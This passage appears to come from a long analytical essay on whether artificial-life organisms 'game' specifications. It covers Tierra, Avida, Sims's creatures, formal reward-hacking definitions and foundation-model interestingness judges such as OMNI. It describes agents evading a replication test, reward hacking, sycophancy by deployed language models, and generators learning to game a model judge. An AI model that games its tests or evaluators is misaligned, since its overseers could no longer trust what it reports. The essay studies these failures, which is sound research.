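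Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, found a similar trend in programs that each train a small neural network to output the program's own source code. When the network succeeds, the program launches two offspring with slightly altered training settings. At most 16 programs could run at once, and when a new one exceeded that limit, a supervising program killed the oldest. Across 500 programs, the average time to replicate fell from 175 seconds to 41. Nothing scored the programs on speed, but a slow program was more likely to be killed before it replicated. The falling times alone could easily suggest that the experimenter was breeding for speed.

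It is easy to infer an objective from behaviour, however. Hubinger and colleagues call whatever a system appears to optimise, judged by what it does, its "behavioral objective", and point out that even a bottle cap arguably has one, namely to behave like a bottle cap. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches among possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A program that breeds robots by distance walked meets this definition because it contains the formula for distance. Tierra does not, because neither its operating system nor its organisms contain a formula that ranks programs by how many copies they leave. Hubinger and colleagues add that they do not expect their analogy with evolution to survive close scrutiny.

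### Fitness functions that nobody wrote

Ray thought of fitness in Tierra differently. In his 1991 paper, he objects that organisms bred by a simulator's criteria are "not free to invent their own fitness functions". In the 1992 version, he reports that Tierra's organisms did invent their own. At first, selection favoured only more efficient versions of the ancestor, which replicated with less processor time. Once some programs could exploit others, an organism's success also depended on its neighbours, and selection began to favour better exploitation and better defence.

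The hyperparasite's habit of measuring itself after every replication shows how self-replication differs from a scored objective. The extra work would slightly lower a score for efficiency, but in a soup with parasites it lets the hyperparasite take over their processors. The habit's value depends on which other organisms are present, and nobody wrote that value into the simulator.

The fitness function Ray describes is therefore implicit fitness, which changes with an organism's neighbours, rather than a formula like the one Sims used. The two descriptions are compatible because selection still favours whatever gets copied. But we can't predict from this alone whether a long genome will beat a short one, or whether an organism would do better with or without a copy procedure.

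In the late 1980s the physicist Norman Packard distinguished extrinsic adaptation, which moves towards a fitness function specified by the researcher, from intrinsic adaptation, which arises from organisms' interactions with their world. Taylor makes a similar division in *Creativity in Evolution* and places Packard's 1988 model, Tierra and Avida among the systems with intrinsic selection. Bedau and Seymour (1995) studied a world of this kind in *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution*. Their agents live on a surface where food reappears periodically, and they survive and reproduce according to how well they find it and what their metabolism requires.

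A changing standard of success is not enough to make selection intrinsic. Taylor describes an experiment in which Danny Hillis evolved sorting algorithms alongside lists of numbers. Hillis rewarded the algorithms for sorting the lists correctly and the lists for defeating the algorithms. Each population's success depended on the other, as it does for hosts and parasites, and the resulting algorithms were better than those evolved against fixed lists. But Hillis had decided beforehand what counted as winning, whereas Tierra's organisms can change what it takes to succeed, for example by making another program's copying code more useful than their own.

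### Fitness as a record

One way to tell whether a calculation is a criterion or only a record is to delete it and see whether the world changes. Without the code that measured ground speed, Sims's software could not have chosen which creatures to breed. If someone deleted every line of Tierra that counts offspring, the soup would run exactly as before, because neither the slicer nor the reaper uses the number of copies an organism has made.

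*Fitness as a Function* (1986), a paper in the philosophy of biology, separates three meanings of "fitness": a genotype's relative rate of increase, the set of properties that make an organism well adapted, and an organism's propensity to leave offspring. If fitness is the rate of increase, the fittest genotypes increase most by definition, which is why critics of Darwin have long complained that "survival of the fittest" is empty. If fitness is a propensity, luck also affects how many offspring an organism leaves. The hand-written replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added to random soups presumably had much the same propensity each time, but it usually disappeared.

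Another problem with the idea that the world maximises copying is that average lifetime copying cannot rise for long in a full soup. When the population holds steady, births equal deaths, so each organism leaves one offspring on average. Ray found that organisms in a newly filled soup generally reproduced only once before dying. If the whole population later evolves to copy five times as fast, organisms also die sooner, and the average is still one. By contrast, a breeder who selects for distance walked can expect the average distance to rise.

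An equation that George Price published in 1970 keeps track of what selection does to any trait. Let z be the trait, such as genome length, and w the number of copies an organism leaves. If copying is exact, the change in the average trait from one generation to the next is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

The bars mark averages, and the covariance is the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when organisms with more of the trait leave more copies. The full equation adds a term for differences between parents and offspring, which is zero when copying is exact.

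Suppose a tiny world contains two hosts and a parasite:

| Organism | Length (z) | Copies left (w) |
|---|---|---|
| Host A | 80 | 1 |
| Host B | 80 | 1 |
| Parasite | 50 | 4 |

The average length is 70 and the average number of copies is 2. The average of w times z is (80 + 80 + 200)/3 = 120, so the covariance is 120 − 2 × 70 = −20. Dividing by the average number of copies gives a change in average length of −20/2 = −10. The six offspring have an average length of (80 + 80 + 4 × 50)/6 = 60, which is also 10 below the parents' average.

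If the two hosts are instead hyperparasites, they might leave 3 and 2 copies, and the parasite only 1. The covariance is then 150 − 140 = 10, and the average length rises by 5 to 75. The covariance has changed sign because the parasite has different neighbours, although no one has altered a score.

The equation works equally well for other traits, such as whether an organism carries a copy procedure. In the first example, two of the three organisms carry one, but only two of the six offspring do. A designer who wanted short programs would welcome that generation and one who wanted self-copying programs would not, but the calculation includes neither preference. The numbers would also be the same if a breeder had chosen the short program and copied it four times. The equation holds in worlds with or without a scored objective, so it cannot reveal a hidden one.

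### "Be copied" or "copy yourself"

Self-replication is hard to game even if it counts as an objective. Gaming an objective means meeting the measure without achieving what the measure is for. If the objective is to be copied, the parasite 0045aaa meets it the same way its host does, by leaving copies, and the objective has no purpose beyond that.

If the standard is "copy yourself", an organism can survive in the soup without meeting it. Ray tested for self-replication by placing an organism alone in a soup, and the parasite 0045aaa fails this test. But the simulator never used the test to decide which organisms lived, and people applying the standard have to decide how much help an organism may have. The hyperparasite can replicate alone, but it also uses processors taken from parasites. The social organisms each carry their own copying code but need a neighbour with the right ending. The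 two fragments that Ray cut from the ancestor fail separately but replicate together. Even the ancestor relies on the virtual machine to find its templates and allocate memory for its offspring.

The two standards are easily confused, as Ray's own records show. One version of his software saved a genotype to disk once it had replicated twice and produced at least one identical offspring. Ray described the resulting collection of more than 29,000 genotypes as self-replicating, yet it includes the parasite 0045aaa. The test for entry was close to "be copied", but Ray's description implied that the genotypes could copy themselves. This was harmless because the collection had no influence on the soup. If Ray had used it to choose which programs to breed for their ability to copy themselves, parasites would have passed his test without having that ability.

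### Measures that stand in for copying

Other measures can mislead in the same way. Genome length is a reasonable guide to efficiency, but Ray notes that the smaller organisms in his soups tended to be parasites. A drop from 80 instructions to 45 could mean that a program had found a more efficient way to copy itself or that it had lost its copying code. Counting births would be just as unreliable, since some of Ray's mutants produced many tiny or empty offspring. Ofria's separate test of replication rate also proved unreliable.

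Tierra's operating system also uses a proxy for genome length, which one organism appears to have exploited. When the slicer takes size into account, it uses the length of the memory block assigned to an organism, which Ray notes is usually the length of the genome. The organism with the unrolled copy loop, which Levy calls 72etq, has a genome of only 36 instructions. According to the 1992 paper, it also has an adaptation that doubles its share of processor time.

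The organism's name begins with its length, and 72 is twice 36, so 72etq probably requested a block twice as long as it needed and received twice the processor time. The adaptation adds three steps to each pass of its copy loop, which copies three instructions in 18 steps. The organism therefore uses six steps per instruction instead of five, but with twice the processor time, it copies as fast as an organism that needs only three.

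Unlike parasitism, this behaviour exploits block length, which Ray had chosen as a measure of genome length. The 70 per cent copying requirement in the later manual could prevent it, since a parent that copied 36 instructions and occupied a block of 72 would reach only 50 per cent.

### RNA in a test tube

A chemical experiment makes it easier to separate what selection did from what people wanted. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to RNA molecules that only had to multiply as fast as possible. They started with the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Inside a cell, this RNA has to carry instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies it. In the test tube, the experimenters supplied purified replicase and the building blocks of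 RNA, so the RNA needed only the sequences the replicase recognised and could lose the rest.

They let the first reaction run for 20 minutes, then moved 0.02 millilitres of the mixture into a fresh reaction of 0.25 millilitres, and repeated this for a total of 74 transfers. Each transfer carried over only about a twelfth of the RNA, so a type of molecule had to multiply about twelvefold between transfers to keep its numbers steady. The experimenters also shortened the reaction time in stages, from 20 minutes to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5, to keep favouring molecules that the replicase finished copying first.

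By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its original length, shrinking from several thousand nucleotides to roughly 500 (about 170,000 daltons). The shorter RNA accumulated 2.6 times as fast by weight. Since each molecule was 17 per cent of the original size, the number of new molecules grew about 15 times as fast (2.6/0.17). Shortness alone does not explain the faster growth, because random fragments of the viral RNA cannot complete replication. The selected molecules had kept what the replicase needed and probably interacted with it more efficiently.

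The protocol had much the same role as Ray's slicer settings. It made speed valuable and removed the need for most viral genes, without examining or ranking individual molecules. Because every transfer brought fresh replicase, the shortened RNA could go on losing the code for that enzyme without the crashes that Tierra's parasites suffer when they run out of hosts.

Whether the result was a success depends on the purpose of the experiment. The National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* recounts that in 1965 Spiegelman carried RNA through fifteen transfers to show that RNA made in a test tube could still infect bacteria. The final product made virus particles as well as natural viral RNA did. In the 1967 experiment, infectious RNA disappeared after the fourth transfer, and RNA production sped up sharply between the eighth and ninth. A researcher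 who wanted infectious RNA but measured only the total amount would have seen that measurement keep improving after the infectious molecules were gone.

Mills and colleagues measured both quantities and wanted fast-multiplying molecules, so they considered the loss of the viral genes roughly what one would expect. An enzyme copied the RNA, but they called the RNA self-duplicating because it determined what the enzyme made. By that definition 0045aaa is self-duplicating too, since its address and length determine what the host's copy procedure copies.

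## Is it specification gaming if nothing was specified?

A Tierran parasite gets copied, which is the only standard of success in its world. Whether it is also gaming a specification depends on what else counts as one. Researchers who collect examples of specification gaming have had to decide this case by case, and their choices are not entirely consistent.

### How collectors sorted the cases

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming from older lists and contributors. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a later version of their list, opens with their definition of the term. In most entries, a system earned a score in an unwanted way. One contributor rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumpers. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back.

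Ofria's organisms and Sims's falling creatures are in the list, and both had a score to exploit. Two other entries mention no score. One describes PolyWorld creatures that lived by eating their young in a world where giving birth used no energy. The other describes a game that simulates evolution, in which the programmer had to remove a strategy that let creatures gain energy by suffocating themselves.

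Tierra has no entry, although the collectors credit fourteen of their examples to Lehman and colleagues, who describe Ray's parasites at length. All fourteen come from two of Lehman and colleagues' four categories, misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging, which covers errors in software or hardware. The parasites are in a third category, convergence with biology. The collectors do not explain the omission, but they seem to have treated that category as a different subject.

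Lehman and colleagues list Ofria's organisms under the heading "misspecified fitness functions", which they describe as gaps between what experimenters ask for and what they think they are asking for. Ofria asked for mutants that did not copy faster in a test, but thought he was asking for mutants that did not copy faster at all. Lehman and colleagues list the Avida organisms that doubled their genomes under "convergence with biology", alongside the parasites.

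The presence of a score does not fully explain this division. The biology category also includes "bloat", the common tendency of programs bred with a fitness function to fill up with code that does nothing. Mutations that land in this code do no harm, so bloated programs have more offspring that work as well as their parents. This advantage, which nobody wrote into the fitness function, lets them spread without cheating on the score. Lehman and colleagues therefore seem to have classified each surprise by its cause, which for bloat and parasites was reproduction.

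A dataset derived from the list gives each entry an intended goal. For PolyWorld's cannibals, the goal is to survive and reproduce "in a biologically plausible manner". The cannibals did survive and reproduce, so they gamed the specification only if their behavior was biologically implausible. That is debatable, since some real animals eat their young.

### What the formal definition compares

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which many researchers use as another name for specification gaming. They compare two rewards. The true reward expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy is the imperfect substitute that the agent learns to maximise. A policy, written π, is a way of choosing actions, and J(π) is the reward it earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies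 π and π′ for which:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes the outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because a robot that cleans the attic earns 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner prefers the second result. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. This proxy omits only the kitchen, so a robot that earns more from it never cleans fewer rooms in total.

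That protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose robot A always cleans the attic and the kitchen, while robot B always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one time in ten. The proxy gives A a reward of 1 and B an average of 1.1, but the owner values A's work at 2 and B's at an average of 1.1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same reward.

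The exception for constant rewards covers worlds with no score. If every organism scores zero, the proxy never ranks one organism above another, so it cannot rank the wrong one higher. Under this definition nobody can hack Tierra, but only trivially, because a constant reward also gives no guidance about what the designer wants.

Sims's creatures have both rewards, the speed score and Sims's own preference. If a falling creature averaged a speed of 2 and a clumsy walker averaged 1, the falling creature would score higher even though Sims preferred the walker, which is the reversal that the definition requires.

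Ofria's test also fits the definition. Let the proxy reward be 1 for a mutant that the test keeps and 0 for one that it deletes. Ofria wanted replication rates not to rise, so let the true reward be the negative of the organism's replication rate relative to its ancestor's. A mutant that openly copies 1.1 times as fast has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of −1.1. One that copies twice as fast but stops during the test has a higher proxy reward, 1, but a lower true reward, −2. The definition uses averages, so it also covers the organisms that performed their task only half the time. If the task doubles their speed, their average proxy reward is 0.5 and their average true reward is −1.5, so they also do better than the openly faster mutant on the proxy and worse on the true reward.

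PolyWorld supplies no proxy. It has a true reward only if someone adds one, as the derived dataset did.

Tierra is even harder to fit into the formula. The number of copies left could serve as a proxy, but the definition assumes a fixed environment in which each policy has one expected reward. A parasite's expected number of copies depends on its neighbours, so the proxy would change with the population. Tierra also lacks a true reward, because Ray wanted variety in the whole soup, and that goal doesn't provide a way to rank individual genotypes. The definition needs a more precise true reward, since the exact values can determine whether a proxy is hackable. If the owner of the house values the three rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together.

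Skalse and colleagues warn that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Sims's corrected score, for example, is probably still hackable because it is unlikely to rank every possible creature exactly as he would. Because the definition only identifies where hacking is possible, we need observation to establish that it happened.

### Definitions since 2025

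Researchers still use this account. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical but repeats the warning about its strictness. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) also compares proxy and true rewards, but deliberately builds a gap between them into a simulated world, which lets the researchers measure exactly how much a remedy reduces the gap.

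Other recent work broadens the older terms or divides them differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, including Lehman and Krakovna, is a sequel to the 2018 collection. It defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and describes two overlapping kinds. In one, the reward is flawed. In the other, the reward may be reasonable, but glitches or omissions in the environment let the agent avoid the challenge. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing, then lists specification gaming as one of six types of reward hacking, separate from exploiting environmental bugs.

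The term's meaning has changed most for language models that have finished training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies "deployment-time specification gaming", in which a model in use exploits flaws in the task it receives. The paper tests models in eight settings, five of which do not involve coding, and its examples include sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A model in use need not be earning any reward, so the term no longer always requires a score. All of these definitions still assume that somebody set a task, which nobody does for a Tierran organism.

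### No objective, no gaming

On the narrowest view, a parasite in a world without a specified objective is not gaming a specification, because there is no objective for it to satisfy. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, likewise describe specification gaming as the result of a flaw in a "designer-provided specification". They distinguish it from cases in which the specification is correct but the system learns the wrong goal, so researchers already exclude some unwanted behaviour from the term.

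The best argument for the narrow view is that it helps the designer choose the right fix. Sims changed what he measured, and falling over no longer scored well. Ray had no score to change, so he could have stopped parasites only by changing what organisms could do to one another, for example by forbidding them to run their neighbours' code. That would also have prevented the hyperparasites and cheaters that he wanted to study.

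A world without an overall objective can still contain smaller ones. Ray's slicer measured an organism's size by its memory block, and 72etq appears to have gained processor time by requesting an oversized block. If so, it satisfied the literal measure but defeated the measure's purpose, which is specification gaming on a small scale.

This objection shows that the question applies to each rule separately, but it does not make parasitism a case of specification gaming. Tierra has no rule meant to test whether an organism can copy itself, so the parasite is not cheating a test. The narrow view is right about parasites, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that gaming cannot occur in a world without an objective.

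### Rules and expectations as a specification

Others could reply that designers specify much of what they want when they write a world's rules, and that their expectations supply the rest. Dharna and colleagues support part of this, writing that rewards and environmental constraints "jointly specify a task". In one of their examples, researchers trained an agent on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues think it would probably not have learned to circle if the targets or the track had been laid out slightly differently. The score alone therefore does not explain the failure.

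A case from the strategy game StarCraft II resembles PolyWorld more closely. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recovered over time. The agents learned to let the shields recover so they could damage them again. Reappearing targets, recovering shields and free births each gave agents an endless supply of something valuable because the designers had not limited it.

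Unspoken assumptions can be part of a specification. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics, and add that such assumptions are often details the designer never thought about. If a simulator's physics is part of the specification when there is a score, it seems odd to exclude it when there is none. The suffocating creatures fit this view well, because their programmer presumably never wrote down that suffocation should not provide energy but clearly assumed it.

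This view is weak because a specification has to distinguish success from failure, and a world's rules only determine what can happen. Every organism in PolyWorld obeyed Yaeger's rules, including those that starved. The designer's expectation does distinguish success from failure, but it is the intended outcome itself. Gaming also requires a literal standard that an organism meets while missing that outcome.

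It is also easy to revise an expectation after seeing the result. Lehman and colleagues mention hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. A designer who dislikes a result may similarly overestimate how clearly the original plan excluded it. Asking what the designer expected beforehand guards against this. Ofria expected replication rates to stay constant, which is specific enough for a result to contradict. Ray, according to Lehman and colleagues, hoped for an interesting and alien tree of life and thought he might spend years tinkering before anything interesting happened, but Tierra produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing. If Ray's expectation was the specification, the parasites met it.

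Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a researcher testing whether a learning algorithm can solve hard problems may welcome a loophole, since finding it shows ability, while the same loophole is a problem for someone who wants a robot to stack blocks. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say they have no objective way to tell the two apart. Ray was studying what evolution can do, so he had reason to welcome a loophole that an engineer would close.

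Rules and expectations can therefore reveal a designer's mistake, such as the one the programmer of the suffocating creatures made. "Rule exploit" is the better name for such cases because it does not imply that the organism had a literal objective that it only appeared to meet.

### Organisms that exploit one another

Neither view covers the organisms on the losing side in much depth. A parasite's success depends on a host, and a hyperparasite's on a parasite, so these may be failures between agents. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) defines such failures as cases where an agent that can do well in some situations behaves in a way that harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. The definition does not require malice or depend on how the agents learn.

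The parasite that meets a hyperparasite fits this closely. Calling a neighbour's copy procedure works when the neighbour is an ancestor, but when it is a hyperparasite, the parasite loses its processor as a result. Social organisms are in a similar position when a cheater settles between them.

Manheim lists five types of failure. One is accidental steering, in which several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not foresee. Another, "goal co-option or direct hacking", seems to describe an organism overwriting another's registers so that the other organism copies it. He also discusses failures between an agent and a regulator. In some electricity markets, software sets prices by known criteria, so a company that owns power plants can schedule maintenance to move prices in its favour. Ofria's test was a regulator in this sense, because it applied a fixed rule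 to decide which mutants stayed. His organisms did not plan as a company does, but selection kept those whose behaviour happened to suit the rule.

This approach identifies a victim and a cause without reference to what the designer wanted, which makes it the most informative account of Tierra's hyperparasites and cheaters. It works less well for the first parasites, whose hosts lose memory to competitors but keep their processors and copy themselves as before. The hosts' own behaviour therefore does them little harm.

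The approach also makes assumptions that digital organisms may not meet. In Manheim's models, each agent pursues a goal by optimising a metric that imperfectly represents it. A Tierran program has neither a goal nor a metric. An observer can treat the number of copies as its outcome, which is enough for the basic definition. But if copies are both the metric and the goal, there is no gap between them, and much of the analysis does not apply. Manheim presents the failures he describes as closely related to specification gaming, so the two categories can overlap.

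A flaw in the environment explains the cannibalism in PolyWorld better than exploitation between organisms does. Being eaten harmed the young, but the cannibals gained energy by eating them because the young were born with free energy. The environment was also at fault in the case of the suffocating creatures, which harmed only themselves.

### The cases compared

The table shows whether each case had a score, a specific expectation, harm to another organism, and a later change to the rules. Together, these four questions separate the cases better than any single label. Specification gaming is possible when a case has both a score and a specific expectation, as Ofria's test and Sims's creatures do. Harm to another organism points to exploitation between agents. A later change to the rules shows that the designer disliked the result, but not that anyone gamed a specification, since the programmer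 of the suffocating creatures also changed the rules.

| Case | Was there a score? | Was there a stated expectation? | Was anyone deceived or harmed? | Did the designer later change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra's parasite | No | Yes, but a broad one: an interesting variety of life, to which parasites contributed | Hosts lost memory to competitors | No, Ray still let organisms run one another's code |
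| Tierra's hyperparasite | No | The same broad one | Parasites lost their processors | No |
| PolyWorld's cannibals | No | Only by implication, since Yaeger gave organisms vision and the ability to learn | Relatives ate the young | The list of examples records no change |
| Ofria's test | Yes, replication rate in a separate test | Yes, replication rates would stay constant | The test results misled Ofria | Yes, he randomised the inputs and then replaced the test |
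| Sims's falling creatures | Yes, average ground speed | Yes, clever limbs or snake-like motion | No other creature | Yes, he stopped rewarding the initial fall |

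## Can a model that judges what is interesting be gamed?

Organisms in Tierra could not game a score for interesting behaviour because Ray never wrote one, so he had to accept whatever evolved. Researchers who want an open-ended system to teach a robot useful skills cannot accept whatever it produces, because nearly everything it might try is useless to them. Since 2023, several groups have therefore used a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) as an interestingness judge to select which tasks or worlds to pursue. The judge's approval determines what the system keeps, so it acts as a scored objective, and a proposal could gain that approval without being interesting.

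### Why formulas for novelty fell short

One way to choose among endless possible tasks is to follow learning progress, practising the tasks where the agent's success rate is changing. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is not enough, because a robot could go on forever learning slightly different silverware arrangements that aren't worth the time.

Earlier researchers had tried to exclude such tasks with formulas for novelty, diversity or curiosity. Zhang and colleagues argue that optimising such a formula often produces results that satisfy it but miss its purpose. For example, an agent rewarded for novelty can generate many solutions that look different but are all trivial. They cite Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Their evidence includes the collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, which two of them,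 Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, had worked on.

Their alternative, Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness (OMNI), relies on a model trained on human writing. People constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so such a model may have picked up a notion of interestingness that nobody has managed to put into a formula.

### One round of OMNI

OMNI trains an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and earns a reward for completing its task. In the basic version, the researchers supply a fixed list of tasks, and OMNI keeps adjusting how often the agent practises each one.

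It begins by testing the agent on every task at regular intervals. If the agent succeeds at a rate p, and an agent acting at random succeeds at a rate r, OMNI records (p − r)/(1 − r), which removes the credit for luck. It keeps a fast and a slow running average of this number and passes both through the function

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

Learning progress is the size of the gap between the two results, so it includes forgetting as well as learning. The function enlarges differences between low success rates, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts about 13 times as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. OMNI gives the most practice to the tasks with the largest gaps.

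OMNI then labels the task with the highest success rate interesting and asks the model which remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do it. It repeats this with the unlabeled task that has the highest success rate until every task has a label. If "collect wood" comes first, the model should mark "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood" as boring, and "place table" might come next.

OMNI multiplies the practice weight of each task its model judges boring by 0.001. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show the same learning progress, this raises the interesting tasks' share of practice from 14 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

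The agent trains on tasks drawn with these weights, and the next test updates its success rates, which changes both filters. In a second version, for worlds with unlimited tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 reads two growing lists, one of tasks the agent does well and one of tasks it has tried but cannot yet do. GPT-4 then proposes three new tasks and writes the success conditions for each.

### What the experiments compared

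Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three worlds. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 numerical repeats of those tasks, and 1,023 tasks that always counted as failures. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 kinds of written instruction. AI2-THOR is a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. They compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with following learning progress alone, and ran each method ten times. The table gives the median number of tasks learned.

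| World | Success rate that counts as learned | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all 1,128 tasks | 20 per cent | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 20 per cent | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 20 per cent | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 60 per cent | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Agents trained with OMNI learned more of Crafter's boring tasks than agents trained with learning progress alone, even though they hardly practised those tasks, presumably because an agent that has learned to find iron once can usually find it again.

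The researchers also wrote an ideal judge by hand, which labelled tasks exactly as they would, and the foundation model did about as well in these main experiments. But Crafter was a fairly easy test, because the model mostly had to apply a rule that its prompt illustrated. The prompt gave GPT-3 worked examples in which an agent could already collect wood and "collect 2 wood" was labelled not interesting. The kitchen result is also hard to interpret. The two baselines drew their tasks from random sequences of up to ten conditions, most of them too difficult, so some of OMNI's advantage comes from proposing tasks that an agent could do.

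Nothing in these experiments adapted to the judge. The task lists in Crafter and BabyAI were fixed, and GPT-4 did not change while it proposed kitchen tasks. The results are good evidence that a model can filter out dull tasks, but the experiments did not test whether it can resist being gamed.

### Tasks written as code and worlds judged by their pictures

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also uses language models to write the worlds. A task generator reads a few similar tasks from an archive, including some that agents failed, and describes a new one. Another component turns the description into code for a physics simulator, including the reward and stopping conditions. If the code does not run, the component gets up to five attempts to repair it. A judge compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. An agent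 then trains on the task, starting from the skills of an agent that solved a similar one. Model-written code checks whether the agent succeeded, and the task enters the archive as solved or, after several revisions, as failed.

Faldor and colleagues describe one run in which agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, while the judge rejected 1. They also did longer runs without training, assuming that agents could solve every task. In those runs, the full system spread its tasks over a wider area of a map of task descriptions than versions without the archive or the judge. But they did only three runs of each version, and by chance alone all three runs of one version would beat all three of another one time in twenty. They also counted the solved tasks that a foundation model rated as interesting. This count kept rising, but a system that selects tasks with a model's approval has an advantage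 when a model also decides which tasks count.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, brought model judgment to artificial life itself. Their method, ASAL, searches for the rules and starting conditions of whole worlds. It judges pictures of each world with CLIP, a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers, placing an image close to text that describes it. ASAL can look for a world that matches a written prompt, such as "a caterpillar", or for a set of worlds that look different from one another. It can also look for a world that keeps producing new sights, by choosing rules θ to minimise

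average over T of [ max over T′ < T of sim(image at T, image at T′) ]

Here sim is CLIP's measure of similarity. A world does well if each of its pictures differs from even the most similar earlier one.

Kumar and colleagues computed this score for all 262,144 rules in the family that includes Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die according to how many neighbours are alive. The Game of Life, long admired by researchers for its variety, ranked in the top 5 per cent. This agreement is encouraging but loose, because the top 5 per cent contains about 13,000 rules. The researchers also judged by eye that CLIP produced more of the variety people notice than a comparison of raw pixels did.

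ASAL uses its score only to select which rules to keep. Within a world, patterns persist or vanish under those rules, as Tierra's organisms do. A world can therefore have no scored objective inside it, even though one was used to select it.

*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the idea by using foundation models to drive a search for continually new developments in Lenia, a smooth version of the Game of Life, whereas ASAL's prompted search aims at targets that a person writes. Model judgment has also spread to research, where, according to Gangloff's *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), a language model now most often decides in practice whether a result is interesting.

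### Twenty names for one task

If the archive already contains the task "push the box to the wall" and a generator proposes it again under twenty new names, such as "shove the crate to the barrier" and "deliver the container to the boundary", a formula that counts new descriptions would record twenty discoveries. A judge that understands English should reject all twenty because they describe the same task for the robot.

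But if the judge wrongly accepts one renamed task in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it accepts two of the twenty on average. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. OMNI-EPIC does not archive the tasks its judge rejects, so the generator can propose the same idea again in other words. The harm is still limited to a few wasted training runs.

The judge's error becomes more common if the generator learns from its verdicts. Suppose ten of the twenty names for the task are plain, and the judge accepts 5 per cent of these. The other ten are grand, such as "a high-stakes cargo rescue", and it accepts 30 per cent of them. On average, 3.5 of the twenty pass. If the researchers then retrain the generator to use each style in proportion to its acceptances, six-sevenths of the next twenty names are grand and 5.3 pass. In the round after that, 5.9 pass. Acceptances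 have risen by two-thirds, although the system still has only one task. This can happen without the generator intending to deceive, just as Ofria's organisms evaded his test without intending to.

Zhang and colleagues present their judge as a way around Goodhart's law, but they also expect any model to develop pathologies once a system optimises against it. Their example is a generator fine-tuned to produce what the judge rates as interesting. They therefore claim that a foundation model measures interestingness better than the old formulas, but not that it is safe to optimise against.

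How much pressure there is to game the judge depends on how the system uses its verdicts. OMNI's agent earns its reward by completing tasks, so it gains nothing by pleasing the judge. The pressure is greater in OMNI-EPIC because accepted tasks become examples for later proposals. If the judge wrongly favours one kind of task, more later tasks can be modelled on it, even though nobody retrains the generator. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the verdict is a proxy reward and human judgment is the true one, and the two are very unlikely to rank every pair of tasks in the same order.

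### Three ways past the judge

Renaming an earlier task can game the judge, because the task looks new but teaches the agent nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this in Crafter by giving each task six names, such as "collect wood", "gather wood" and "harvest wood". GPT-3 recognised the renamed tasks and called them boring. This was too strict, because the agent treated the names as unrelated and had to learn each one separately. The agent learned 307 tasks with GPT-3 as the judge, compared with 389 under the researchers' own labels. When the researchers added to the prompt that the agent learned each name separately, the number rose to 393.

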